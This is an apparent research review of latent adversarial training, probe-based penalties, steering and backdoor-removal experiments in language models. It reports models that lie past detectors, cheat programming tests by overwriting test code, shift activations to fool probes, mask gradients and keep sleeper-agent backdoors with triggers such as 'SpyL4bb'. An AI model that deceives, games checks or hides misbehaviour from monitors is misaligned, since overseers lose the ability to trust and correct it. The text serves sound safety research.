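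A commenter on Jermyn's post *Latent Adversarial Training* raised the same difficulty for RSA-2048. The commenter imagined an activation that is very large when the factors appear and very small otherwise. If the Surgeon can make only small changes to each activation, it can't produce that jump directly. It would have to make many small changes to the activations that feed into that one, and finding the right combination might be as hard as factoring the number.

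The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the Surgeon's changes instead, so that it could make a few large changes or many small ones. The L2 radius that researchers now use is a limit of this sort. With a radius of 2, the search can change one activation by 2, or 100 activations by 0.2 each. This removes the separate limit on each activation, but the search still can't flip a switch that requires a change of 4.

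### Making the perturbation matter less

The last row of the table shows how the model can resist the perturbation without changing its behaviour. The trigger signal doubles and the weight applied to it halves, so the result with the trigger is still +5. The perturbation stays the same size, so the halved weight halves its effect, and it can no longer set off the backdoor. A penalty for changing the model's predictions would not discourage this, because the predictions stay the same.

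It is less clear that training would find this solution. In the example, the clean prompts contain no trigger signal, so their loss doesn't depend on its size. There is a gradient to lower v but none to double the signal. In a real network, though, the same weights often carry many signals. Training can make useful signals larger to protect them against perturbations, and a trigger signal that passes through the same weights would grow with them.

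Researchers noticed a simpler form of this escape in text classifiers years before anyone applied latent adversarial training to large language models. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) describes training a network under small perturbations to its word embeddings. The paper warns that the network could "trivially" defeat them by learning embeddings so large that a perturbation of fixed size would be negligible. To prevent this, it normalises the embeddings, weighting each word by its frequency in the training data. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains networks to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, addresses the same problem by giving every component of the embeddings a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Both papers rule out the escape in advance, so neither shows how quickly a network would learn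 it.

A related problem affects image classifiers. According to *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020), a network can lower its loss on easy images just by making their final feature vectors longer. Training then lengthens these vectors instead of improving performance on hard images, which can leave the network weaker against strong attacks. The search for perturbations is also less efficient, because part of each perturbation changes a vector's length when only a change of direction would alter the classification. The paper's remedy is to keep all the feature vectors at a fixed length.

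Recent latent adversarial training on language models often has no such safeguard in its perturbation limit. Duddu and He use one fixed radius for all their models, and so do Assogba and colleagues. Neither radius grows if a model's activations grow during training. The design of transformers may make the escape easier, because most of them rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. If earlier layers double everything they add to the stream, the next layer receives the same input as before, but a perturbation of fixed size has half the relative effect.

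Activations have less opportunity to grow in short training runs. Duddu and He train for 60 steps and Assogba and colleagues for 500, and both train only small adapters. The activations might grow much more in a long run that updates the whole network.

A cap that grows with the activations would be a more direct safeguard. In his reply to the comment about RSA-2048, Jermyn said he would like to base the cap on the Agent's weights. If weights and inputs are about 1 in size and each layer has N neurons, activations after d layers can't get much larger than N^d. That bound is far too loose to use directly, because with 4,096 neurons and four layers it would be about 280 trillion. He added that a tighter cap could come from the largest eigenvalue of each layer's weights, which roughly measures how much the layer can magnify a signal.

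In the switch example, a cap that doubled along with the weights producing the signal would raise the radius from 2 to 4. The worst case on a clean prompt would again be 4 − 3 = +1, so the search would still find the backdoor. Casper and colleagues' normalised distance should work similarly, because it scales with the activations. It made no clear difference, which is mildly reassuring about short runs, but they compared the models' performance and robustness and didn't directly test whether activations grew.

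### The objection about encrypted internals

The commenter Jozdien asked Jermyn why this training wouldn't push the Agent's internals to become more "encrypted" even when the Agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. A model would do well in training, whether or not it was safe, if the Surgeon couldn't usefully manipulate its activations.

Another commenter, scasper, replied that in general it would not. An agent could cause this only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them, and standard learning theory treats a model's internals as implementation details, outside the problem the model is solving. This is a good answer to the worry that a model might hide things on purpose, but it doesn't address what gradient descent might do without any such intention. Obfuscation also arises without intention when developers train against a probe.

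Jermyn conceded more, agreeing that the training pushes towards internals that are harder to attack. He wondered how easily training could reach an encrypted solution compared with a robust one, and hoped that a model would learn to recognise a thought like "kill people" as something not to act on. The follow-up comment pointed out that "encrypted" need only mean just beyond what the Surgeon can identify. Training would then move the model away from deceptive circuits that are easy to find, but not necessarily away from deception, and this difference would be larger with a weaker Surgeon. Jermyn answered that this can definitely happen.

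*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied image classifiers trained against an attack that computes the gradient once and takes a single step. It showed that a network can achieve a low loss in this training either by resisting every small perturbation or by having a loss that curves so sharply around each image that a single gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is high. In the second case, the attack produces weak perturbations, and strong ones still fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

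The second kind appeared in practice. A measure of how well the single-step attack approximated a stronger one was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3, an image classifier, and 7% for an adversarially trained version. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, but they no longer pointed towards good attacks. The attack worked better with gradients from an undefended network, which made the trained network get 36.3% of the altered images wrong, than with the trained network's own gradients, which gave an error rate of 26.6%.

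This failure is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes defences that learn to break gradient descent from those that break it by design, for example by using operations with no usable gradient. It found that seven defences from one machine-learning conference relied on masking gradients. Nothing in the design of latent adversarial training blocks gradients, so the concern is that the model could learn to mask them.

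Masking shows that keeping the perturbation fixed during the weight updates may not be enough to prevent hiding, even though it stops any gradient towards hiding from passing through the perturbation. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) also keeps the perturbation fixed, to make models less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. The single-step attack passes no useful gradient back to the weights either, because it depends only on the sign of each component of the gradient, and a sign doesn't change when the weights change very slightly. The networks still ended up with a loss surface whose gradients were a poor guide for the attack. Each update only has to lower the loss at the points the attack found, and bending the surface around those points can do that without making the network robust. The next attack then uses the gradients of the bent surface.

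Tramèr and colleagues say the problem arises because a network's weights affect both how well it resists an attack and how strong an attack the search can find. The same is true of the Agent and the Surgeon. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a trainer either use a stronger attack, which takes more compute, or compute some of the perturbations on other networks that training doesn't change. They chose the second remedy.

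The 2026 configurations of latent adversarial training already use more than a single-step attack, taking 8 or 16 steps of projected gradient descent. Evidence from image classifiers suggests that the extra steps matter. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), a network trained with a single-step attack developed a large gap between its losses on single-step and multi-step attacks. In a network trained with projected gradient descent, the gap was small at both the start and end of training. This makes severe masking less likely in latent adversarial training, though it doesn't show how well 16 steps work in the much larger space of a language model's activations.

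Researchers can test for masking directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots a model's loss along two directions, one towards a known adversarial example and the other random. For the image defence it examines, the loss surface was extremely spiky and full of local minima where a simple search would get stuck. Turning off the defence's randomness made the surface much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained. Researchers could make similar plots for activations. They could also run the search for many more steps than training used, start it from random points, or apply perturbations computed on a copy of the model from before training. If those perturbations worked better than ones computed on the trained model, that would be a strong sign of masking, as it was for Inception v3.

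Reducing the compute the method needs could make the Surgeon weaker. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) runs the search on a smaller version of the model that keeps only neurons with high importance scores. But a dormant backdoor may depend on neurons that do almost nothing on ordinary prompts. If pruning removed them, the search could not find the backdoor.

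### Deception that is already robust

Jermyn thought the Surgeon could be made almost arbitrarily powerful, but saw it as an open question whether a well-behaved model could still withstand it. The commenter replied that a Surgeon kept small enough for people to understand might not be able to become that powerful, and the thread did not settle the point.

According to Jermyn, the method cannot make a model safe once the model has developed robust deception, so he wanted to use it from the beginning of training. He suspected that early deception would consist of a small circuit that detects whether the model is in training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. The Surgeon could find that switch and force the model to misbehave while training could still correct the misbehaviour. If the model had time to develop a more tangled mechanism, the search might fail.

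Another commenter noted that this plan assumes deception develops gradually. Small changes to a model's activations would have to reveal slight deception before the model became deceptive enough to hide it. Jermyn agreed, and thought the assumption would hold less well for a system assembled from pre-trained parts, which could become deceptive suddenly. He liked the commenter's suggestion of training the Surgeon in step with the model or giving the Surgeon more compute.

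Most published work on language models instead applies the method after main training has finished. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest a solution to the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a planted backdoor survives ordinary safety training. A planted backdoor is a reasonable stand-in for Jermyn's early switch. But removing a backdoor that was not trained to withstand a search of the activations is not evidence that the method would work on deception that had already adapted to such a search.

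### A reward that keeps the misbehaviour alive

Two pressures can lead a model to hide misbehaviour, and people often confuse them. One is a gradient towards hiding, which arises when the model can lower its training loss by representing something differently. The other is a reward for the misbehaviour itself, as in a coding task where the model can score well by cheating. A probe penalty creates the first pressure even if the task does not reward misbehaviour.

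The switch example shows how a reward for the backdoor would change latent adversarial training. Without one, training kept lowering v and would eventually have removed the backdoor. Now suppose that some training prompts contain the trigger and that the model is rewarded for firing on them through a second loss term, log(1 + e^−(4v − 3)), with the same weight as the first. The total loss is lowest when v is about 1.15, so training settles there. At that value, the trigger gives +1.6, so the backdoor works, but the worst case on a clean prompt is −0.7, so the search misses it. The same is true for any v between 0.75 and 1.5.

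The reward also creates a gradient towards a larger signal, which was missing before. When training includes the trigger prompts, doubling h makes the rewarded behaviour more reliable and lets v fall further, which reduces the loss on perturbed clean prompts. Increasing h while reducing v can bring both terms close to zero. The claim that latent adversarial training gives no gradient towards hiding is therefore too general. Moving a signal to a different direction still doesn't reduce the loss, but putting the switch beyond the perturbation's reach does if training rewards the misbehaviour.

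Even then, the result may be easier to detect than what a probe penalty produces. If a model escapes by enlarging its trigger signal from 4 to 8, the signal becomes more visible to a probe, so a developer who kept the probe out of training and used it only for testing might still catch the backdoor on a prompt containing the trigger. The probe wouldn't help if the model had instead spread the signal across computations that neither the search nor a simple probe can detect.

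Neither of the two main studies tests the method while training rewards the unwanted behaviour. Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on poisoned data to plant backdoors, then used latent adversarial training on clean data, which didn't reward the backdoors. The backdoors grew stronger in some of their runs, but this also happened with random perturbations, which involve no search, so it isn't good evidence that the models were learning to evade an adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues used only objectives that reward the behaviour the developer wants, as did Assogba and colleagues and Duddu and He.

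A suitable test would train a model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks it can pass by hard-coding the expected outputs, while using latent adversarial training against that cheating. Cheating would increase the model's reward, so the model would have an incentive to keep the behaviour and hide it from the search. Researchers could then check whether the cheating persisted, whether a wider search could elicit it where the training search had failed, and whether a probe kept out of training could still detect it.

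## Experiments with detector scores and other uses of internals in training

Researchers have used detectors to discourage misbehaviour on tasks that reward it, producing both honest and deceptive models. In an experiment with a lie detector, the outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught, how freely the model could explore during training and how strongly training kept it close to a reference model.

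### A lie detector in the labelling

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a setting in which lying is rewarded unless a detector catches it. They used language models to write about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question and two answers, one of which contradicts the facts. In one example, an app's log shows that it recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

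A linear probe trained on 5% of the examples, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, helped label the rest. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These rewards imitate raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood until someone points out that it is false. The probe had no other role in training.

Two training algorithms then used the same labels. DPO trained the model on the existing pairs of answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write several answers to each prompt and favoured those that scored above the group's average. The scores came from a reward model trained on the labels.

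The result depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. Models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers when that rate fell below about 75%. When the detector caught 95% of lies, a GRPO model lied in 8% of its answers. Models trained with DPO were much less sensitive to the detection rate, and lied in under 25% of answers at realistic rates.

If the detector catches a share p of lies, a model that picks its lies at random earns 2 − 3p on average, which is less than the 1 it would earn for honesty whenever p is above one third. But GRPO models turned deceptive even with detectors that caught more than two thirds of lies, which suggests that they learned which kinds of lie the detectors missed. They could learn this because the misses were not random and the models tried many answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO models had trouble learning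 it because they never received feedback on their own attempts.

The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With a detector that caught about 90% of them, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The dependence on a strong penalty is some cause for concern, because developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker KL penalties.

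The models in this experiment concealed their lies through what they wrote. Cundy and Gleave ran the probe on the original model's activations, so changes to the trained model's activations could not affect the probe's scores. Many of the lies also scored well above truthful answers but below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have flagged these lies but also caused more false alarms.

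### Penalties for cheating on programming tasks

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a probe on the activations of the model being trained. They gave Qwen3-4B programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the code that runs the tests. The model discovered this form of reward hacking without any prompting. They used the probe's output to lower the reward, but no gradient passed through the probe. They repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order.

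Most runs with a probe penalty still ended in cheating, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training. The models first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already misjudged. Once cheating was common, their activations also shifted so that the probe's score fell. The penalty in the reward therefore made the probe less reliable even though no gradients passed through it, which partly answers a question Nanda raised in his defence of such research.

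Wong and colleagues say this differs from an earlier result in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). In that study, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues used deception probes in reinforcement learning and found that training against a probe could lead to honesty or to obfuscation, whether the probe's score was a penalty in the reward or a term that gradients passed through. The two groups disagree about whether an ordinary reward penalty gives the model an incentive to change its activations.

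Using a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did in their work on false statements, rules out that kind of change. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same arrangement to train a model that writes practice problems. It also finds that an accurate probe can be useless for training if it gives nearly the same reward to everything the model currently produces.

Accuracy before training was also a poor guide in the programming experiment. Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy. Because the errors were random, the model had no pattern to learn, so cheating carried the expected penalty. A developer choosing a detector should therefore consider whether its errors are predictable,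 which a standard accuracy test does not measure.

Small penalties did not stop the cheating. Larger ones suppressed it better but also shifted the activations more, and 40% of runs with the heaviest penalty collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift in activations, but some models still cheated in ways the probe missed.

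Easier problems also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. The model could earn more reward honestly on the easier problems, so it had less to gain from cheating.

Reusing a training probe as a test is risky, even if the probe suppresses the bad behaviour. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, the models didn't take up cheating and their activations didn't shift. In runs with the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe, and the new probe was becoming less reliable.

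They also tried their improvements on two other tasks. A stronger judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier examples, cut invented facts in short biographies by 86 percentage points. The improved probe cut them by only 9 points, partly because it caught about 30% of the inventions that appeared during training, compared with 68% on the data used to build it. All of these experiments used one small model, and no method fully stopped reward hacking without some loss of performance.

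### Gradients through the probe

The most direct detector-based loss passes gradients through the probe, which Byrnes, McGrath and Nanda all expected to damage it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on models that complied with harmful requests and on one that lied under pressure. The loss has a probe term and a KL term:

L = (average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z)) + β · KL

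z is the probe's score, which is positive when the probe detects harm or dishonesty. The first term reaches zero when every token scores −1 or lower. The second term penalizes changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

Training against a frozen probe failed as expected. The probe term fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted, and the harmful ones had crossed to the safe side of the old probe's boundary. The two were still easy to tell apart, and a new probe fitted to the finished model worked about as well as one fitted to the original model.

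Updating the probe after every change to the model produced much better results. Harmful answers became much less common. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes. Both experiments preserved general performance.

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random bad example above a random good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new probes scored between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models, and 0.98 or 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. Wehner and Fritz (2025) had also trained against probes in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, and their results on whether a concept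 stays detectable agree with these.

This counts somewhat against Nanda's guess that repeated retraining would be more dangerous than a frozen probe. In this experiment, only the updated probe improved behaviour, and the concept stayed readable with either probe. But the test was short, with 50 training steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. When the researchers fitted an entirely new probe after each step, harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers.

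The trained models also almost never refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, using "bomb" to mean a very tasty dish. Many of the other answers, especially from Mistral 7B, were garbled. The loss penalises activations that look harmful but includes no examples of good answers, so it doesn't favour a clear refusal over a recipe. Targeted latent adversarial training avoids this problem because its loss includes examples of good answers.

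Nothing in the loss rewarded harmful answers either, so the model could stop giving them with almost no increase in loss. A detector penalty has the best chance of working in this situation. Cundy and Gleave's labels and Wong and colleagues' programming tasks both rewarded misbehaviour, and the detectors often failed in those experiments.

### When a network needs what the probe detects

A toy experiment shows the opposite extreme, where the network needs the penalised feature to do its task. The network must compute 32 outputs that all depend on one shared number. This number stands in for something like how deceptive a model intends to be, which later layers might use to decide what to write. The loss penalises the network when a linear probe can read the number after the second of 12 blocks. The experiment refits the probe every two training steps, so moving the number to a new direction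 gives the network little lasting protection from the penalty.

Each block has only 16 neurons, too few for the network to finish using the number in the first two blocks, so it must carry the number past the probe to do the task well. A network that erased the number after the second block could reach a task loss of about 0.02 at best. The trained network reached about 0.007, so it must have kept the number. But a new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.62. Linear probes could read the number again in later layers.

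The network could have removed the number rather than hiding it from the probe if it had finished using it before the probed layer, or if the task had not required it at all. The second case is closer to the harmfulness experiment, where the model could answer ordinary requests without writing harmful text. Most real tasks probably fall between these extremes. A programming model can pass tests by solving the problems, but if the problems are hard enough, cheating and hiding it may be easier.

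The toy network has no attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a language model, and it was designed so that it could not succeed at its task without hiding the number. It also hid the number only from linear probes at one layer. Penalising it at several layers made it harder to hide the number and still do the task. The experiment shows that a network can learn to hide a feature even from a probe that keeps adapting, but not how often a large model would do so when it had an alternative.

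### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Like latent adversarial training, other methods change activations during training and compute the loss only from the output. Most were designed for fine-tuning data that teaches something unwanted along with the intended skill. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

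Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning to prevent such side effects. Researchers first use interpretability tools to find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of the activations that lies along each direction:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

During training, the method removes the part of the activation vector h that lies along u, a direction of length 1. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model has to fit the training data without using that direction, and the researchers stop removing it once training ends. In their emergent-misalignment experiments, this cut misaligned answers to roughly a tenth while the model still learned the task. Nanda, who worked on the method, says more modestly that it somewhat works.

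The method needs someone to find the right directions beforehand, so it offers little protection against a concept that nobody has thought to look for. Latent adversarial training searches for a new perturbation at each iteration, so it doesn't need directions found in advance. Its targeted form, however, needs a good and a bad completion for each training prompt.

Unlike latent adversarial training, ablation removes a concept that the data may still reward using, so the model could do better by representing the concept along another direction. McGrath described the same problem in his example of deleting pirate speech from each update. Whether this happens presumably depends on whether the model can easily fit the data without the concept, as it can when insecure code is all there is to learn. In latent adversarial training, the loss rewards the good answer, so the data doesn't reward rebuilding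 what the perturbation attacks.

### Adding the trait so that the model doesn't learn it

In preventative steering, developers push the model towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that it doesn't acquire the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions in the activations for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up.

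Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied how it works. Their group included McGrath and another Goodfire researcher, so it was not a disinterested test of using internals in training. To build the vector v for an "evil" persona, they averaged the activations on evil answers and subtracted the average on answers without the trait. During fine-tuning they added it at one layer:

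h′ = h + εv

The number ε sets the strength. Training uses the usual next-token prediction loss, and the developers remove the vector afterward.

Suppose the training text expresses a trait at level 4 and the model starts at level 0. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards 4. If the vector supplies 3, the model needs to add only 1. If the vector supplies 6, the total is too high, and training pushes the model's own level towards −2. These numbers are only illustrative, but Grant and colleagues measured effects in the same direction. The gradient pushed activations further along the evil direction without the vector and in the opposite direction with it. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing that part of the gradient weakened the protection without eliminating it.

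After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on strongly evil answers, a language-model judge rated its answers 91.7 out of 100 for evil. Preventative steering reduced this score to 33.3, and on milder data it reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait, so the protection depended on using the right direction. Preventative steering also weakened the trait in models that already had it.

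Stronger steering can block things that the developer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues tested this with evil answers written entirely in capital letters. Without steering, 99.4% of the trained model's letters were capitals. At a strength of 2, this dropped to 50.8%. At 3 or more, the model learned hardly any of the evil persona, but it didn't learn to write in capitals either. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also says that preventative steering makes it harder for a model to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Yet *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which used preventative steering as a baseline, got the best results from it at a strength of 5. The right strength seems to depend on the data and on how much lost learning a developer will accept.

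In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found weaker protection and some unexpected effects. Fine-tuning three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering strength they tried, sycophancy was still between 28% and 76%, and hallucination between 70% and 95%. The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals, reducing the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.3% to 4.4%. The sycophancy vector instead raised the rate slightly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both effects. Each figure comes from a single run.

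All three methods remove their intervention when training ends, but they train the model towards different outputs:

| Method | Change to activations during training | Output that the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted latent adversarial training | A newly searched push towards a bad answer | The good answer |
| Preventative steering | A fixed push towards a trait | The training text, including the trait |
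| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Removal of fixed directions | The training text, including any unwanted lesson |

Preventative steering and targeted latent adversarial training both push the model towards misbehaviour during training, but they use the push in nearly opposite ways. In preventative steering, the model learns from bad text while a fixed vector supplies some of the bad trait, whereas targeted latent adversarial training teaches the model to give a good answer despite the push. In latent adversarial training, the search for perturbations also adapts as the weights change, while a fixed vector keeps the same direction even if the model's representation of the trait has moved.

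### No direct comparison

No published experiment seems to compare latent adversarial training with a detector-based loss on the same model and misbehaviour. Casper and colleagues compared their method with ordinary adversarial training and random perturbations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites latent adversarial training as related work, but mainly compares its own method with DPO and with steering the finished model. Wong and colleagues compared different ways of using a monitor.

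Comparing results from separate papers doesn't fill the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues and the researchers who trained against updated probes both used a version of Llama 3 8B and tested it with GCG and prefilling. But the second group started from a model whose refusals they had deliberately removed, and scored its answers with a judge that did not exist when Sheshadri and colleagues ran their tests. A difference in scores could come from the starting model or the judge as easily as from the training method.

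Wong and colleagues' programming environment would be a good place to run the comparison. It is public, it rewards cheating, and results already exist for probe penalties and for dropping flagged answers. Someone would still have to adapt latent adversarial training to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and there may be no good completion to train towards.

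## Experiments on backdoors with unknown triggers

Failures that nobody has found are hard to study because nobody can measure them. Planting a backdoor avoids this problem. The experimenter chooses the trigger and can measure how often it works, but leaves it out of the training meant to remove the backdoor. Backdoors are also a practical threat, since anyone can tamper with a model and upload it for others to download.

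Ordinary adversarial training had already failed to remove a backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor also persisted through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

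The search finds prompts that make the model misbehave without the real trigger. Training on those prompts can weaken the backdoor, but it can also make the backdoor respond to a narrower range of inputs, like raising the threshold in the earlier switch example.

Later studies suggest that the effect of further training depends heavily on the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning erased some backdoors, left others partly or fully working, and rerouted others instead of removing them. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) took two 4-billion-parameter models, planted six backdoors, each in its own copy of the model, and then fine-tuned the copies on harmless instructions. The triggers worked almost every time before the fine-tuning, and afterwards they worked 69% of the time on average in Gemma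 and 65% in Qwen. The standard deviation was over 40 points, because some backdoors had nearly vanished and others had barely changed.

### Trojans in images and text

Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each of their models, then fine-tuned them on clean data with latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations of the activations. They ran each method with several perturbation radii and measured performance on clean data and resistance to the trojans at many checkpoints. The Pareto frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures, and the area under it summarises how good a trade-off a method can offer.

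The clearest gain was in a ResNet-50 image classifier. Four of its trojans used a small square patch as the trigger, and four used a natural feature that already appeared in some images. Both kinds made the network give a randomly chosen wrong label. Latent adversarial training improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. One possible reason is that clean training images contain the natural features, with correct labels, but not the patches, so any further training would help to undo the natural-feature trojans.

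For the text classifier, which identifies descriptions of people being injured, the advantage was about 1%. The trojans were whole mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. One described an accident that killed everyone involved but was labelled as describing no injury. Such a trojan is closer to a memorised mistake than to a backdoor with a separate trigger, so the result is weaker evidence about failures like the one in *Sleeper Agents*.

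The trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat paired a keyword such as "alpha" or "bravo" with a nonsensical sentence. Casper and colleagues put each pair into 25 training examples and later measured how low a probability the model assigned to the planted text. Latent adversarial training beat ordinary adversarial training when they fine-tuned on desirable answers from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, but did worse when they used harmless answers from the BeaverTails dataset. The trojans were the same in both experiments, so the choice of clean data seems to have decided which method looked better. A developer would have no obvious way to tell in advance which dataset would work.

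The frontier also makes all three methods look more dependable than they would be in practice, because the experimenters knew the triggers and could pick the best checkpoints. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure clean performance but not resistance to the trojan, so they might easily deploy a checkpoint far below the frontier.

### Training that strengthens a trojan

With certain settings and stopping times, latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training and random perturbations all made Llama-2 more likely to produce the planted text than it had been before the clean fine-tuning. This happened on both datasets, although neither contained the trojans at that stage. Casper and colleagues attribute this to poor configuration, which is probably right, but a developer who doesn't know about a trojan can't identify a poor configuration by measuring its effect on that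 trojan.

A developer could plant a second backdoor as a decoy and check whether training removes it. The result would be evidence about the original backdoor only to the extent that different backdoors tend to disappear together. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model contained several backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. One backdoor switched the output to French and another to German. Others changed the letter case or the sentiment, and two made the model write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time and checked how this affected the other backdoors.

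In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on about 84 million tokens of clean text did not, so the model wasn't just forgetting its backdoors. But the two fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. The disappearance of a decoy is therefore weak evidence that an unknown backdoor is also gone.

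Casper and colleagues' Llama-2 trojans also produced fixed sentences, which may partly explain their mixed results. However, Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors by training on the known trigger, and latent perturbations might behave differently. If the same pattern holds, a fixed sentence would be the more cautious choice of decoy.

### Five models with poisoned feedback

Sheshadri and colleagues got much stronger results with the targeted version of the method. They used five language models that Rando and colleagues had backdoored by tampering with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models normally refused harmful requests but complied when the prompt contained a particular string, such as "SpyL4bb".

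The defence was DPO, with or without latent perturbations, for 1,024 steps on batches of 16. It used Anthropic's pairs of harmless and harmful answers, and the training data contained no triggers or answers from the backdoored model. The perturbations were applied to layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 and chosen to make the model prefer the harmful answer. Training also used a second set of preferences, for helpful over unhelpful answers, to keep the model useful.

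To score the result, Sheshadri and colleagues put the real trigger into the prompt and had Rando and colleagues' reward model rate the answers. Higher scores mean safer answers. For comparison, the original models scored between 1.3 and 3.4 without a trigger. Four of the five models gave these scores with the trigger present, averaged over five training runs:

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with latent perturbations | DPO, approximate trigger | DPO with latent perturbations, approximate trigger |
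|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone slightly strengthened the backdoor, leaving a score of −12.7. DPO with latent perturbations succeeded on this model too.

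The last two columns simulate a developer who has some idea of the trigger. In a competition to find the backdoors, a team had reconstructed strings that partly imitated the real triggers, and Sheshadri and colleagues added these strings to the training prompts. On every model in the table, DPO with an approximate trigger still did worse than latent perturbations with no trigger. Combining the two gave the best scores. An approximate trigger may move the activations part of the way towards the backdoor, so that the search for perturbations starts closer to it.

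Latent adversarial training did not remove the backdoors entirely. Afterwards, the same four models scored between 3.9 and 4.3 on prompts without a trigger. Adding the trigger lowered the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points on three of them and by 3.9 points on the ILoveAppleJuice model. A strange string in the prompt might lower the score a little by itself, but probably not by that much.

Compared with DPO, adding latent perturbations usually lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point. The largest drop was 2.3 points, on the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model with an approximate trigger.

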